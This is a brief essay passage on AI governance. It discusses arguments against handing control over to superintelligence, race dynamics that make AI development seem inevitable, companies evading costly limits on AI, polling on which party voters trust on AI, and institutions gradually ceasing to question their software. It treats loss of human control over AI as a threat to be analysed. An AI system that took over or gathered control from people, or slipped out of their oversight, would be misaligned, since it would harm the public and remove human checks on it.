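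In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that most AI companies know a handover to superintelligence is unwanted but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. That would prevent a deliberate handover, but ordinary institutions could still come to depend on less capable systems.

Believing that something is inevitable can help bring it about. A company that expects its rivals to continue has little reason to stop alone, and by continuing it confirms what the rivals expected. Limits on AI face a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the more a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and that countries that give up the economic benefits may fall behind those that don't. They therefore expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

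Voters who want to keep AI under human control also have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. Local voters have sometimes been able to block a data centre because its owner needs a site and a permit, but a housing department may not need anyone's permission to gradually stop questioning its software.
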